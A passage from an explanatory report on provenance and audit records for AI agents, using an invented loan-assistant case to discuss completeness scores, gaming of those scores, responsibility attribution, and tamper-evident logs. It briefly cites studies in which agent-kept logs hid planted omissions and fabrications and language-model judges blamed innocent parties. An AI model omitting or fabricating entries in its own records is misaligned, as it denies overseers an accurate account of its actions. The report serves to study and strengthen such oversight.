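The paper's explanations come from SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, so its score does not measure whether anyone recorded sources or policies. Pathak also claims that the large transactions, 12% of the total, accounted for 78% of the inadequate explanations, but the published figures give roughly a third (0.12 × 0.62 / 0.23 ≈ 0.32). The paper gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the EU's transparency duties for high-risk systems, but that original date no longer applies.

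### Can anyone measure completeness?

All these formulas require the bank to know what a complete record would contain. This is manageable for fields, because the bank wrote the list of required fields. It is much harder for events because, as with the coverage measures for a single run, an unrecorded event is absent from the record being scored.

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) shows how far the two views can differ. In Wong's experiments, a language model proposes changes to machine-learning programs, and separate software tests each change and logs the result. For two tasks, Wong also ran a version that logged only successful trials, while an independent observation log counted every trial.

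| Task | Trials that ran | Trials in the success-only log | True completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting responses to bank marketing | 20 | 7 | 0.35 |
| Training a small language model | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Someone with only the first log would find seven trials, all properly recorded, and might score it as 7/7. The second log was empty, as it would have been if nobody had run the task. Together the logs missed 43 of the 50 trials. That isn't a typical rate of loss, because the version was designed to omit failures and Wong chose the tasks to cover different failure rates. But a bank could easily build the same fault into its software by saving only recommendations that pass the policy check. The log would then omit the loan assistant's blocked first attempt and still look perfect.

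Wong's normal version achieved 100% provenance completeness over 1,445 trials. A trial counts as complete if it has five identifiers, for the proposal, the change, the run, the measurement and the decision. The software calculates all five from the trial's number, so they exist even if the run crashed before producing a measurement. The result confirms that the software worked as designed, but someone would still have to check that each identifier leads to some evidence.

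To measure event completeness, the bank needs a separately instrumented run. It could proceed like this:

1. Prepare test applications that will produce known events, including a blocked attempt and a missing approval.
2. Have the database, the policy search, the calculator and the loan system each keep an independent log.
3. Combine those logs and the planted events into a reference list.
4. Calculate the share of the list that appears in the assistant's record.
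5. Delete some fields and entries from the record, and confirm that the score falls.

Zhao proposes a similar test but has not yet run it. The tester would remove evidence from a log and re-sign the shortened version, so signatures alone would not expose the deletion. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the log kept by an agent's own software contained 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Linking the entries cryptographically exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

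This kind of test gives only an estimate, because the live system may lose different events and the reference list can miss some, such as a phone call between the loan officer and the applicant. Banks also have no public test to use instead. In their survey of 71 works, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that evaluates the whole chain of provenance, though their search was not exhaustive.

### A completeness rule that blocked every complete file

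Even with a reference list, a check can mistake a complete record for an incomplete one. Salas tested this in two further studies of MATRIX. The check applies a rule that specifies which kinds of authority a file must contain, such as a policy from a particular department. If one is missing, the software passes the case to a person instead of letting the model decide.

In Study 4, Salas tested the rule on two cases that lacked a required kind of authority, running them 12 times in all. The model, Phi-4, never suggested passing the case to a person, but the rule forced the handoff in all 12 runs. In 120 runs of 12 complete cases, the rule never intervened wrongly. However, Salas had written both the cases and the rule, and added the requirements for the complete cases only after seeing that the rule caught the incomplete ones.

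In Study 6, separately instructed AI agents prepared 30 files without seeing the rule. Other AI reviewers, who had not seen it either, judged 23 of the files incomplete and seven complete. The rule blocked all 30, so its accuracy was 23/30, or 77%, the same as for a rule that blocks every file regardless of its contents.

Salas then changed how the software interpreted the files and tried again on a balanced set of 40. The rule blocked all 20 incomplete files and admitted three of the 20 complete ones. Because Salas had already seen the original files, this was a diagnosis of the fault rather than a new test. The software had followed its instructions correctly, but they described completeness in a way that fitted Salas's own files and almost no one else's.

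A bank with a strict gate could have the same problem. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 applications have incomplete records, and that its rule blocks all 50 but also 85% of the complete ones, as in the second set. The rule would stop about 860 applications, of which only about one in 17 would be incomplete. Officers would soon start approving blocked applications without checking them. Before the bank lets a completeness score block anything, it should test the score on records that other people prepared, and report how many complete records it blocks as well as how many incomplete ones it catches.

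### Arbitrary weights and double counting

The 0.15 provenance weight in the first scoring rule is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it affects the ranking of the two recommendations compared earlier. The first has higher quality (0.90 against 0.80) but a weaker provenance record (0.60 against 1). It ranks higher at a weight of 0.15, ties with the second at 0.20, where both score 0.84, and ranks lower at any higher weight. If a bank publishes only the final scores, readers cannot see the judgement that decided the ranking.

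Ahuja describes five established ways to set weights but used none of them for the published defaults. In one, experts compare the dimensions two at a time, which takes 21 comparisons for seven dimensions. Another calculates the weights from the variation in existing scores, but a vital dimension might hardly vary and so get little weight. The method Ahuja considers most rigorous records which outputs reviewers accept or reject and works out which dimensions predict their decisions. If the bank's officers routinely approve recommendations without checking the policy version, this method would give the policy version almost no weight, even though they should check it.

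Averaging also treats the steps on a scale as equal. On Ahuja's scale, a 0 for traceability means no sources, a 1 means that most claims are untraceable, and the difference between 4 and 5 is whether the document clearly separates quotation from paraphrase. Ahuja's equal-weighted results are robust where the gap is large, as between Llama and the other models, but they can't support a distinction as fine as 4.31 versus 4.30.

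Double counting can make provenance weigh more than its stated weight. Missing sources would probably lower three of Ahuja's dimensions, namely traceability, source discipline and reviewability, which have a combined weight of 0.40 for extraction. If each drops by two points, the average falls by 0.80, whereas the same drop in traceability alone would lower it by 0.30. The bank may want this effect, but it should decide on it deliberately. Double counting also occurs in the simpler rules if Q already includes some provenance. A reviewer who can't find the policy version may mark the recommendation down for accuracy, and multiplying by P then penalises the same gap again. To avoid this, the bank could supply the correct policy separately for the reviewer to score accuracy against.

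### How people and systems could game the score

When a score affects approvals, someone has a reason to raise it with little effort, and a larger penalty for missing provenance gives them more reason to invent it. Adding one of the loan's two missing elements would raise the weighted average by 0.03, the subtraction score by 0.10 and the product by 0.18, and would change the gate's result from fail to pass.

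The gate also doesn't specify which element to add, so a busy department will choose the easier one. It could fill the human-review field by having officers click "confirm" on a screen they haven't read, which would raise P to 0.80 with the policy version still missing. A check that tests only whether a field is present would not detect the sham review, as Brandes's emptied record showed.

Zhang and colleagues list other ways to manipulate measures that rely on web sources, including fake sites that imitate trusted ones and pages written to rank well in searches. Their suggested defences include limiting how much any one site can contribute and checking for duplicated evidence. For the bank, the most useful defence is probably to have someone open the sources for a random sample of records each month. The assistant should have no influence on the scoring, as with fields marked "not applicable".

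Comparing the score with that of a trivial alternative would also help. Zhao gives the example of a tool that looks for AI agents with more permissions than they need. The tool scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, but its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 overall and slightly beat the tool on two of the sources. For the bank, the trivial alternative would be a record filled with standard text. If that record scores nearly as well as a real one, the score measures whether the form was filled in.

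### Reporting provenance separately

The bank doesn't have to combine the numbers. Wong reports measures of the record alongside each task's score, and Salas treats a correct outcome and a sound record as separate properties that can't substitute for each other. In the study of policy citations, direct retrieval's choice of actions was perfect but its citations were poor, and a single average would have hidden that difference behind a respectable score.

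Separate reporting seems the better default for a decision about one applicant. A composite is more useful for sorting a long queue, such as deciding which of 5,000 old loan files to inspect first, where a rough order is enough and nobody's application depends on it. For the invented loan, the officer could see this instead of 0.855 or 0.54:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the recommendation | 0.90 |
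| Record elements present and checked | 3 of 5 |
| Missing elements | Policy version, human review |
| Essential element missing? | Yes, the policy version |
| Action | Hold the decision until someone confirms the policy |

The officer can act on the last three rows by looking up which version the assistant applied, recording the review, and releasing the decline if the minimum was 1.20. If the assistant used the draft, the quality score of 0.90 was also wrong.

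## How do records help an organisation assign responsibility?

In the longer version of the invented loan example, the assistant first recommended approving the loan under the draft of version 8, but a policy check blocked the recommendation. Suppose instead that the check had failed, a loan officer had confirmed the approval, the bank had lent the money even though the loan did not meet version 7, and the borrower had stopped paying.

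When the bank's managers ask who was responsible, they may be asking who acted, who authorised the action, what caused the outcome, or who should answer for it. The answers can involve different people, and the evidence for them is in different records.

| Party | Part in the approval | Record | What the record can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit committee (policy owner) | Approved version 7 and circulated the draft | Policy register | Who authorised the 1.20 minimum, and that nobody had authorised 1.10 |
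| Model supplier | Released the model | Release notes, and the model version in the run log | Which model acted, and whether it had recently changed |
| Deployment team | Let the assistant search a folder that contained the draft | Change log, with approvals | Who gave the assistant access to drafts, and on whose authority |
| AI assistant | Applied 1.10 and recommended approval | Log of the run | What the assistant retrieved, calculated and recommended |
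| Loan officer | Confirmed the approval | Review entry in the loan system | Who authorised the loan, when, and with what on the screen |

Together, these records can show who acted and who authorised each step. They cannot show that the draft caused the approval, because the assistant might have recommended approval anyway. They also cannot determine who should be held responsible for the loan, which depends on each person's duties and what that person could have known at the time.

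### Tracing an action back to a person

Even identifying who acted can be hard, because software usually acts through a machine account. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that these machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, and warns that accountability can break down wherever one agent hands work to another. If the loan assistant and a nightly reporting program share one account, the database log identifies the account but not the program that made the query.

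Nian and colleagues, whose five audit conditions include responsibility attribution, propose two measures of how well a record preserves these links. For each action sᵢ, let ρ(sᵢ) be the true responsibility chain, listed from the component that carried out the action back to whoever started it. Let ρ̂(sᵢ) be the longest unbroken stretch of that chain that an auditor can recover, starting from the component that acted. If S is the set of actions that matter to the bank's policies, then

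AC = |{sᵢ ∈ S : |ρ̂(sᵢ)| = |ρ(sᵢ)|}| / |S|

ACD = (1/|S|) Σ |ρ̂(sᵢ)|

Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of actions whose whole chain survives in the record. Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average number of parties recovered per action. Suppose the loan officer started the run by opening the application, and take four of the actions that followed:

| Action | True chain | Parties the record identifies | Recovered length |
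|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search | Search tool → assistant → officer | All three | 3 of 3 |
| Ratio calculation | Calculator → assistant → officer | Calculator | 1 of 3 |
| Recommendation | Assistant → officer | Both | 2 of 2 |
| Offer letter | Mail service → letter program → officer | Mail service and officer | 1 of 3 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so AC is 0.50. ACD is (3 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4, or 1.75. The offer letter counts for only one party even though the record contains the officer's name, because without the letter program nothing connects the officer to this letter.

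Depth is hard to interpret without knowing how long the true chains are. The true chains here average 2.75 parties, so a depth of 1.75 means that the record omits an average of one party per action. A simpler system whose chains all have one party would score only 1.00 with a perfect record.

A bigger limitation is that the chains run back only to the person who started the action, here the loan officer. A bank could therefore score perfectly on both measures and still have no record of the credit committee, the supplier or the deployment team. None of them started the search, but the deployment team determined what it could find. Nian and colleagues allow for joint outcomes by replacing the chain with a graph, which has a link wherever one component's output influenced another's action. In practice, even the simple chain is often incomplete. Nian and colleagues' runtime tool records the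 component that acted and its session, but not the full chain of delegation.

### Joining technical changes to approvals

To find the deployment team, an auditor needs the record that Ojewale and colleagues propose, which covers the assistant's whole history and links technical events to decisions. These decisions include approvals, waivers (permissions to depart from a requirement) and attestations (formal statements that something is true), each recorded with its reasons and scope. Ojewale and colleagues also propose versioning prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, so that every change can be traced to a person and a time.

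For the loan, with more invented details, part of such a record might look like this:

| Date | Technical event | Linked decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The team selects a model release | The model risk committee approves it for small-business loans and names an owner |
| 9 March | The team tests the assistant on 500 old applications | None |
| 12 March | The team adds a policy folder, including drafts, to the search index | The owner waives the usual check for drafts until 26 March, to meet the launch date |
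| 16 March | The assistant goes live | The committee approves the launch, citing the tests of 9 March |
| 7 April | The assistant recommends approving the loan | The loan officer confirms |

The run log for 7 April would show that the assistant retrieved a draft. An auditor would need the longer record to learn that someone knowingly postponed the check that would have removed the draft, and that the waiver had expired twelve days before the loan. If the waiver were in an email that didn't mention the index change, the auditor might never connect the two.

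The committee's approval of 16 March is also weaker than it looks, because the tests before it covered an assistant that could not see drafts. For a release to be valid, Azarang requires the authorisation to come from someone entitled to give it, have the right scope, cover what the team actually deployed, and come in the right order relative to the evidence. The evidence must also describe the deployed configuration. The bank's committee was entitled to approve the launch and did so after the tests, but the tests preceded the index change and so did not describe the assistant that was deployed.

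Azarang found a similar fault in a real release process. The field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. The process authorised the release anyway. Azarang's conditions would catch such a mismatch, but they are formal checks, and a committee that approved a release without reading anything could still pass them.

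### Why the order of events does not show cause

The order of entries in a log doesn't show that the assistant relied on the draft. It could have relied on a note about the applicant's long history with the bank instead. To find out, someone has to rerun the assessment with a different search result.

Even that test can mislead. Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial run of four steps. The first three, a₀, a₁ and a₂, each give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only a₁, a retrieval, matters. The last step, a₃, is a tool call that copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

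y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃

In the original run, the retrieval and the tool call both gave 1, so y was 1. An auditor redraws one step, reruns the later steps, and records the average change in y. The later steps can use fresh random numbers or those from the original run.

| Step redrawn | Change in y, fresh random numbers | Change in y, original random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 |
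| a₁ (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| a₂ (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 |
| a₃ (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the test uses fresh random numbers, an irrelevant step looks exactly as important as the retrieval, because redrawing a₀ also reruns the retrieval and the test counts the resulting change as an effect of a₀. Reusing the original random numbers removes this error.

A measured effect of zero still does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval, so y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5(1 − a₁), which is 0.5 whatever the retrieval gives. The retrieval affects the outcome by two routes that cancel out. A step that always gives the same result will also show no effect when someone redraws it. The bank's calculator always returns 1.15 when it divides 115,000 by 100,000, so the bank would have to force a different value to test the calculation's influence.

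Investigators can also disagree because they are asking different questions. Mahale compared two rules over 60 runs of the artificial chain. The first selects the last step that clearly affected the outcome, which was the tool call in every run. The second selects the step with the largest effect, which was the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale considers both defensible, since the first identifies where the outcome became settled and the second identifies whose action made the difference. At the bank, the first rule would probably select the officer's confirmation, while the second might select the policy search. Investigators who blame either step should state in their report which question they were answering.

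### Records that allow a replay

Mahale's proposed specification has four levels of record, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What an auditor can do | What the bank would keep for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| L0, ordinary logs | Monitor the system as a whole | General documentation and whatever events the bank chooses to log |
| L1, reconstruction | Put the steps in order and see which outputs each one used | One identifier for the run, the type, input and output of every step, and the fixed rule that turned the results into an outcome |
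| L2, replay | Rerun one step with a changed action, with the original randomness elsewhere | The key behind each random choice, the model's word probabilities, the exact software and hardware, each tool's side effects, and the outside data as they stood |
| L3, contestable attribution | Defend the finding against a challenge | The run's records for as long as the system's documentation, coverage of every company involved, and a count of cases where the method gave no valid result |

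Mahale judges that most monitoring tools already deliver L1, which is enough to describe what happened with the loan but not to test that explanation. At L2, the bank could rerun the policy search so that it returned only version 7, keep everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changed to a decline. The replay must not send a second offer letter, so the software has to identify tools that have outside effects, block them, and record that it did so.

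Exact replay is difficult even when a model's setting for random variation is zero. Mahale cites an experiment in which researchers sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed because the server groups requests into batches and the arithmetic changes slightly with the load. A bank that uses a supplier's shared servers would therefore have to repeat each test many times and disregard any effect smaller than this background variation. It should also decide early whether it wants replay, because engineers can derive the random choices from a recorded key with no extra effort when they design the system, but nobody can add the keys afterwards.

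No company has yet tried to meet the specification. Mahale also designed, but could not run, an experiment to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight, such as the slowest or the wordiest, are the ones that caused the decision. Nobody can rerun the loan officer's decision, so an organisation would need testimony, or a trial with other officers, to judge whether the officer would have rejected the loan if the screen had displayed the word "draft".

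### Several causes at once

A replay tests one change at a time, but the draft, the expired waiver and the officer's quick confirmation may all have contributed to the loan. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a method for grading several causes together. They designed it for groups of robots and AI agents, and it works in five steps:

1. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on.
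2. The operator defines the harmful outcome as a condition that software can test.
3. Software discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
4. It searches the remaining commands, and any required actions that nobody took, for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome.
5. It reruns the incident with those changes to confirm the result.

Each cause gets the grade

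1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is the set of things that would have to change and W is the set of other facts that must stay fixed for the change to work. A party's grade is the highest grade of any cause it took part in. Suppose two programs could each approve the loan alone, and both did so wrongly. Stopping one would have made no difference, so X contains both and each program gets 1/2. If the loan had needed both approvals, stopping either would have been enough, and each would get 1. The grades are therefore not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

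The final report separates four findings: what each party's duties were, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. For example, if a loan officer skipped a required check that could not have revealed the draft, the officer breached a duty but did not cause the loan.

Du and Chen tested the method on two kinds of failure. One came from a group of language models (a planner, three solvers, an aggregator to combine their answers, and a checker) working on school mathematics problems with planted faults. The other came from simulated robot incidents based on 42 public accident records. The error is the total difference between the reported grades and the true ones.

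| Method | Error, language-model group | Average error, simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values (average contribution across combinations) | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita with no access to the correct mathematical answers did about as well on the first test, with an error of 0.159. Methods that name only one responsible party did badly on that test because 138 of the 145 failures had two, a solver that made the error and an aggregator that would have prevented the harm by doing its duty.

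Du and Chen worked out the true grades for the simulated accidents with the same theory of causation that Audita applies, so its perfect score shows that the software carries out the theory correctly. The score doesn't show that a court, or the bank's staff, would divide responsibility in the same way. Findings of culpability also depend heavily on the standard of duty. They flipped in 69.8% of cases when the researchers changed only that standard and kept the causal facts fixed.

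The results for the language-model judges are more directly useful to a bank. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one. The judges named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In 74 other accidents, the only fault was that someone failed to stop a machine before a worker entered. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt included whoever failed to stop the machine among the candidates. A manager who pastes the loan log into a chatbot and asks who was at fault will probably get a name, even if the log doesn't support blaming anyone.

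Audita also needs conditions that few banks could meet today. On 184 logs that nobody could rerun, taken from another benchmark, it identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges. It also misses influence that bypasses the record. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, the method missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not shift that share onto anyone else. At the bank, it would also miss a phone call in which a manager urged the officer to approve the loan.

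### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Sometimes only the final text survives. Suppose one model summarised the applicant's accounts, another wrote the recommendation, and someone pasted both into a report without saying which wrote what. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to recover the authorship. While each agent writes, software slightly shifts its choice of words in a pattern set by that agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys later scores each stretch of text against every agent:

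f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

Here xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's pattern, and w is the number of tokens in the stretch. The software looks for places where the best-fitting agent changes and assigns the text between them to one agent.

With four to six agents, the marking scheme attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models working from unmarked text attributed less than 33% correctly. Other marking schemes reached 74% to 84%, so marking the text with any of these schemes provides much of the benefit.

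A second experiment gives much lower figures, of 21% to 24%, for runs from which the researchers had removed all agent identifiers. *Auditable Agents* reports both ranges together, and a reader could easily take them for a fall in accuracy once the identifiers disappear. They measure different things on different data. The 82% to 87% is the share of tokens credited to the right author, and the auditor had no identifiers in that experiment either. The 21% to 24% is how often a language model found the agent that caused a failure, which is difficult even with a complete log. A fair comparison stays within the second experiment:

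| How the model searched for the agent at fault | Marked text, identifiers kept | Marked text, identifiers removed | Unmarked text, identifiers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 54.2% | 24.5% | 4.2% |
| Read one step at a time | 33.1% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Repeatedly halved the log | 42.7% | 22.0% | 0% |

Removing the identifiers cut accuracy by between a third and slightly more than half. Marking the text restored some of the lost accuracy, but the model still named the wrong agent, or none, in more than three quarters of cases.

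In the loan case, marked text might show which model wrote "the ratio is above the minimum", but it could not recover the policy version or the officer's approval if nobody had recorded them. The agents must also apply the marks as they write, which requires control over how the model chooses words. A supplier may not offer that control. Nian, Cao and colleagues add that heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and they did not test deliberate forgery.

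### Evidence split between companies

The logs usually still exist, but no single company has all of them. For the loan, an outside accounting service knows where the 115,000 came from. The model supplier knows exactly which software answered the request and may hold reasoning that it does not share. The bank has the policy search, the waiver and the officer's confirmation. Each could keep excellent records and still be unable to explain the approval without the others. Ojewale and colleagues note that failures in such supply chains often arise where one organisation's part meets another's.

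The EU's log-keeping duties cover only the logs a company controls, so Mahale's L3 requires either one company accountable for the whole run, or a shared identifier that every company stores, with a document stating who holds which part. The bank cannot achieve this by itself, but it can negotiate for a contract that requires the supplier to store the bank's decision number with each request, keep the entry for as long as the loan lasts, and disclose it in a dispute.

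A shared number lets an auditor combine the companies' records, provided that each company hands its records over. Nian and colleagues list a harder case as an open problem, in which companies with partial records would have to reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the full record. Marked text would help a little because the companies would need to share only their keys with the auditor, but it would identify only who wrote each passage.

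### Who should answer for the loan?

In the 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" to computing. When many people contribute to a system, each can blame someone else, and the organisation may conclude that nobody is responsible. At the bank, the supplier can truthfully say that its model followed the text it was given, the deployment team that it had a waiver, the credit committee that it never approved the draft, and the officer that the assistant recommended the loan.

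Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, warns that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Records can make this worse. The officer's confirmation is probably the clearest entry in the loan file, with a name, a time and an unambiguous action. The decision to index the drafts may be recorded only in an engineer's notes, so a manager who reads just the loan file will see no one involved except the officer.

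To help assign responsibility, records need to show what authority and time the officer had and what the screen displayed, as well as what the officer did. Suppose the officer had to review 90 recommendations that day, spent 40 seconds on this one, and saw "ratio 1.15, above minimum" with no policy version. This evidence suggests that responsibility lies with whoever designed the screen and set the workload, rather than with the officer. If the screen had read "minimum 1.10, source: unapproved draft" and the officer had an hour, it would be fair to expect an explanation from the officer.

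Ojewale and colleagues give a hypothetical medical case with the same structure. An AI assistant drafts notes after patients' visits, and clinicians remain formally responsible for checking them. Months later, a hospital finds a cluster of delayed follow-ups on abnormal test results. The individual notes would lead an investigator to the clinicians who signed them. The investigator would also need to know how often clinicians across the hospital accepted drafts with few changes, and who approved extending the tool from a few early users to everyone. If nearly all clinicians accept nearly all drafts, the fault probably lies in how the hospital introduced the tool.

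Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, turn this idea into a formula. A party's causal contribution κ is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if someone had neutralised that party's decisions. Responsibility also depends on whether the party could have foreseen the harm:

responsibility(p) ∝ κ(p) × F(p)

F(p) is 1 if a reasonably informed person in that role should have foreseen the harm, and 0 otherwise. An officer therefore can't avoid responsibility by ignoring a clear warning, nor can a supplier by choosing not to test. Any responsibility that the formula does not assign to individual parties goes to institutions that had the power to close the gap, and the total must be 1.

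Suppose κ is 0.6 for the deployment team, 0.3 for the officer and 0.1 for the supplier, and that only the team could have foreseen the problem. The officer and the supplier then bear no responsibility, although both contributed to the loan. But the formula doesn't determine how much the team bears. It allows 0.6 for the team and 0.4 for the bank as an institution, or 1 for the team and nothing for the bank. Someone has to choose the division, as well as estimate κ and decide what each party should have foreseen. Hu and colleagues tested whether software can detect a failing run from its early steps. Early detection is useful for preventing harm but doesn't show whether such a division of responsibility is fair.

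Records are more reliable for showing that an accusation is unfair than for reaching a fair verdict. How well they protect an accused officer also depends on who controls them. A bank that wants to blame the officer has good reason to produce the record of the officer's confirmation and little reason to produce the workload figures. The bank should therefore decide in advance to record authority, time and screen contents for every review, and give an accused officer the same access to those records as the investigating managers.

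## What do complete records cost, and do they help reviewers?

A bank that wanted to blame the loan officer could do more than hold back the workload figures. It could edit the log. Append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures make such edits harder to hide. Suppose the log of the invented loan has three entries:

1. The calculator returned 1.15.
2. The assistant recommended a decline under version 7.
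3. The loan officer confirmed the decline.

### How a log reveals changes

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let users edit or delete old ones. This stops a clerk from changing the 1.15, but not an administrator who can access the underlying file.

A hash chain can expose what the administrator did. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, a change of one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

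h₁ = H(start, entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Here H is the hash function and "start" is a fixed value. Suppose the administrator changes entry 1 to 1.25, so that the decline looks like the officer's mistake. An auditor who recalculates h₁ gets a different value from the stored one. If the administrator replaces h₁ as well, h₂ no longer matches. The administrator has to replace all three hashes to hide the change, but a computer can do that almost instantly.

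The bank therefore needs to keep a copy of h₃ where it can't change it, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every evening. If anyone rewrote the chain, its last hash would differ from the auditor's copy. The auditor should also record the number of entries. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so if someone deletes entry 3, the other two still verify.

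A hash chain remains valid if its final entry is deleted, and tests can miss this weakness. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) made 2,000 random changes to chained logs, including 500 deletions. The software detected every one, so the trials probably never deleted the final entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested deletions at ten positions, and a plain chain missed only the one at the end. The chain also missed all ten forks, in which the log's owner keeps two versions and shows them to different people. Each version is consistent on its own, so an auditor can detect a fork only by comparing the version they were given with a hash published earlier.

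A digital signature shows who signed an entry. The bank's software signs h₃ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, but the bank can rewrite its own log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues note that signing a log later cannot show that nobody altered it beforehand, so a signature made on the day the applicant complained does not show that the log was left unchanged in the weeks before.

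| Protection | What it guards against | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Edits and deletions by ordinary users | Changes by someone who can bypass the software |
| Hash chain | Edits, reordering, and deletions before the end | Removal of the last entries, or recalculation of the whole chain |
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | Changes by whoever holds the key |
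| Last hash and entry count held by an outsider | Later changes to anything the hash covers | Changes made before the outsider received the hash |

Nian and colleagues grade integrity on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. The scale has no level for a hash held by an outsider, although this is probably the most valuable protection in a dispute with the bank itself.

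### Why an intact log can still be wrong

None of these methods tests whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If entry 3 records that the officer reviewed the accounts, but the officer only clicked a button, the false entry still gets a valid hash and signature. Nakrani's guarantee explicitly assumes honest recording.

Hashes and signatures also do not show that the log is complete, because leaving out an action changes no hash or signature. The limit that Zhao proved for records written by the audited party therefore applies even if an outsider holds the hashes. Zhao uses two terms from financial auditing to distinguish these problems. "Occurrence" means that the recorded events happened, and "completeness" means that every event was recorded.

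Agent software rarely provides the independent second record that would expose an omission. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the program running the agent wrote the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest routing every tool call through a gateway on special hardware, which could prove to an outsider that it was running unmodified software. They have not built this yet.

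### What recording costs

Keeping complete records takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that some of them helped to build. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the organisation's rules, and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a loan officer would not notice the difference. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

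Other researchers report much shorter times for narrower tasks:

| Source | What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Writing one hash-chained entry | 22 microseconds |
| Nguyen and Husain | Checking a tool call against the rules and writing a signed, chained entry | 24 microseconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Writing one structured, chained entry | 48 microseconds (median) |
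| Nian and colleagues | Intercepting a call, sending it to a separate service, scanning it and checking the rules | 8,300 microseconds (median) |

The 24-microsecond figure comes from *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), which simulated eight organisations whose agents work together. The simulation ran in a single process, whereas Aegis sends each call to another service and waits for a reply. This difference probably explains much of the gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their 48 microseconds as added time, but their plain log already took 20, so the protection itself added about 28.

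The false alarms could cost the bank far more than the delay. The invented loan involves four tool calls. If Aegis wrongly flags 1.2% of calls independently, the share of loans with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.988⁴ ≈ 0.047

That is about 47 false alarms in every 1,000 loans. If an officer needs ten minutes to clear each one, they take nearly eight hours of staff time, compared with about 33 seconds of added computing delay for all 1,000 loans. The ten minutes is an assumption, and six false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a bank comparing such products should consider the false alarm rate before the computing delay.

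The entries also take little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. At that size, the eight actions in the longer version of the loan take about 4 kilobytes, and 100,000 such loans take about 410 megabytes. The stored copies of documents take much more space. A 2-megabyte scan of a set of accounts takes as much as about 3,900 entries.

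Checking the log is also quick. Nakrani's software verified a chain of 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds.

Publishing hashes where the bank cannot change them can cost almost nothing or a lot. Bindschaedler and colleagues put one hash for every 100 events on a public blockchain, a ledger copied across many independent computers. They projected that covering 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Fees vary, so these figures are only illustrative. The researchers consider a public blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone neutral to hold the hashes. A bank and its outside auditor can agree on someone, so emailing the hashes to that person daily would be enough.

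Extra model calls, such as the repeated runs that test whether a document influenced an answer, cost more than hashing. A bank could afford such tests for a sample of loans or for disputed ones, but perhaps not for every loan.

None of the timing tests includes the hours people spend writing reasons, approving exceptions or reading the log. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, so reviewers need software to filter and summarise them. If a language model writes the summaries, the bank has to check the summaries as well.

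### Keeping evidence without exposing it

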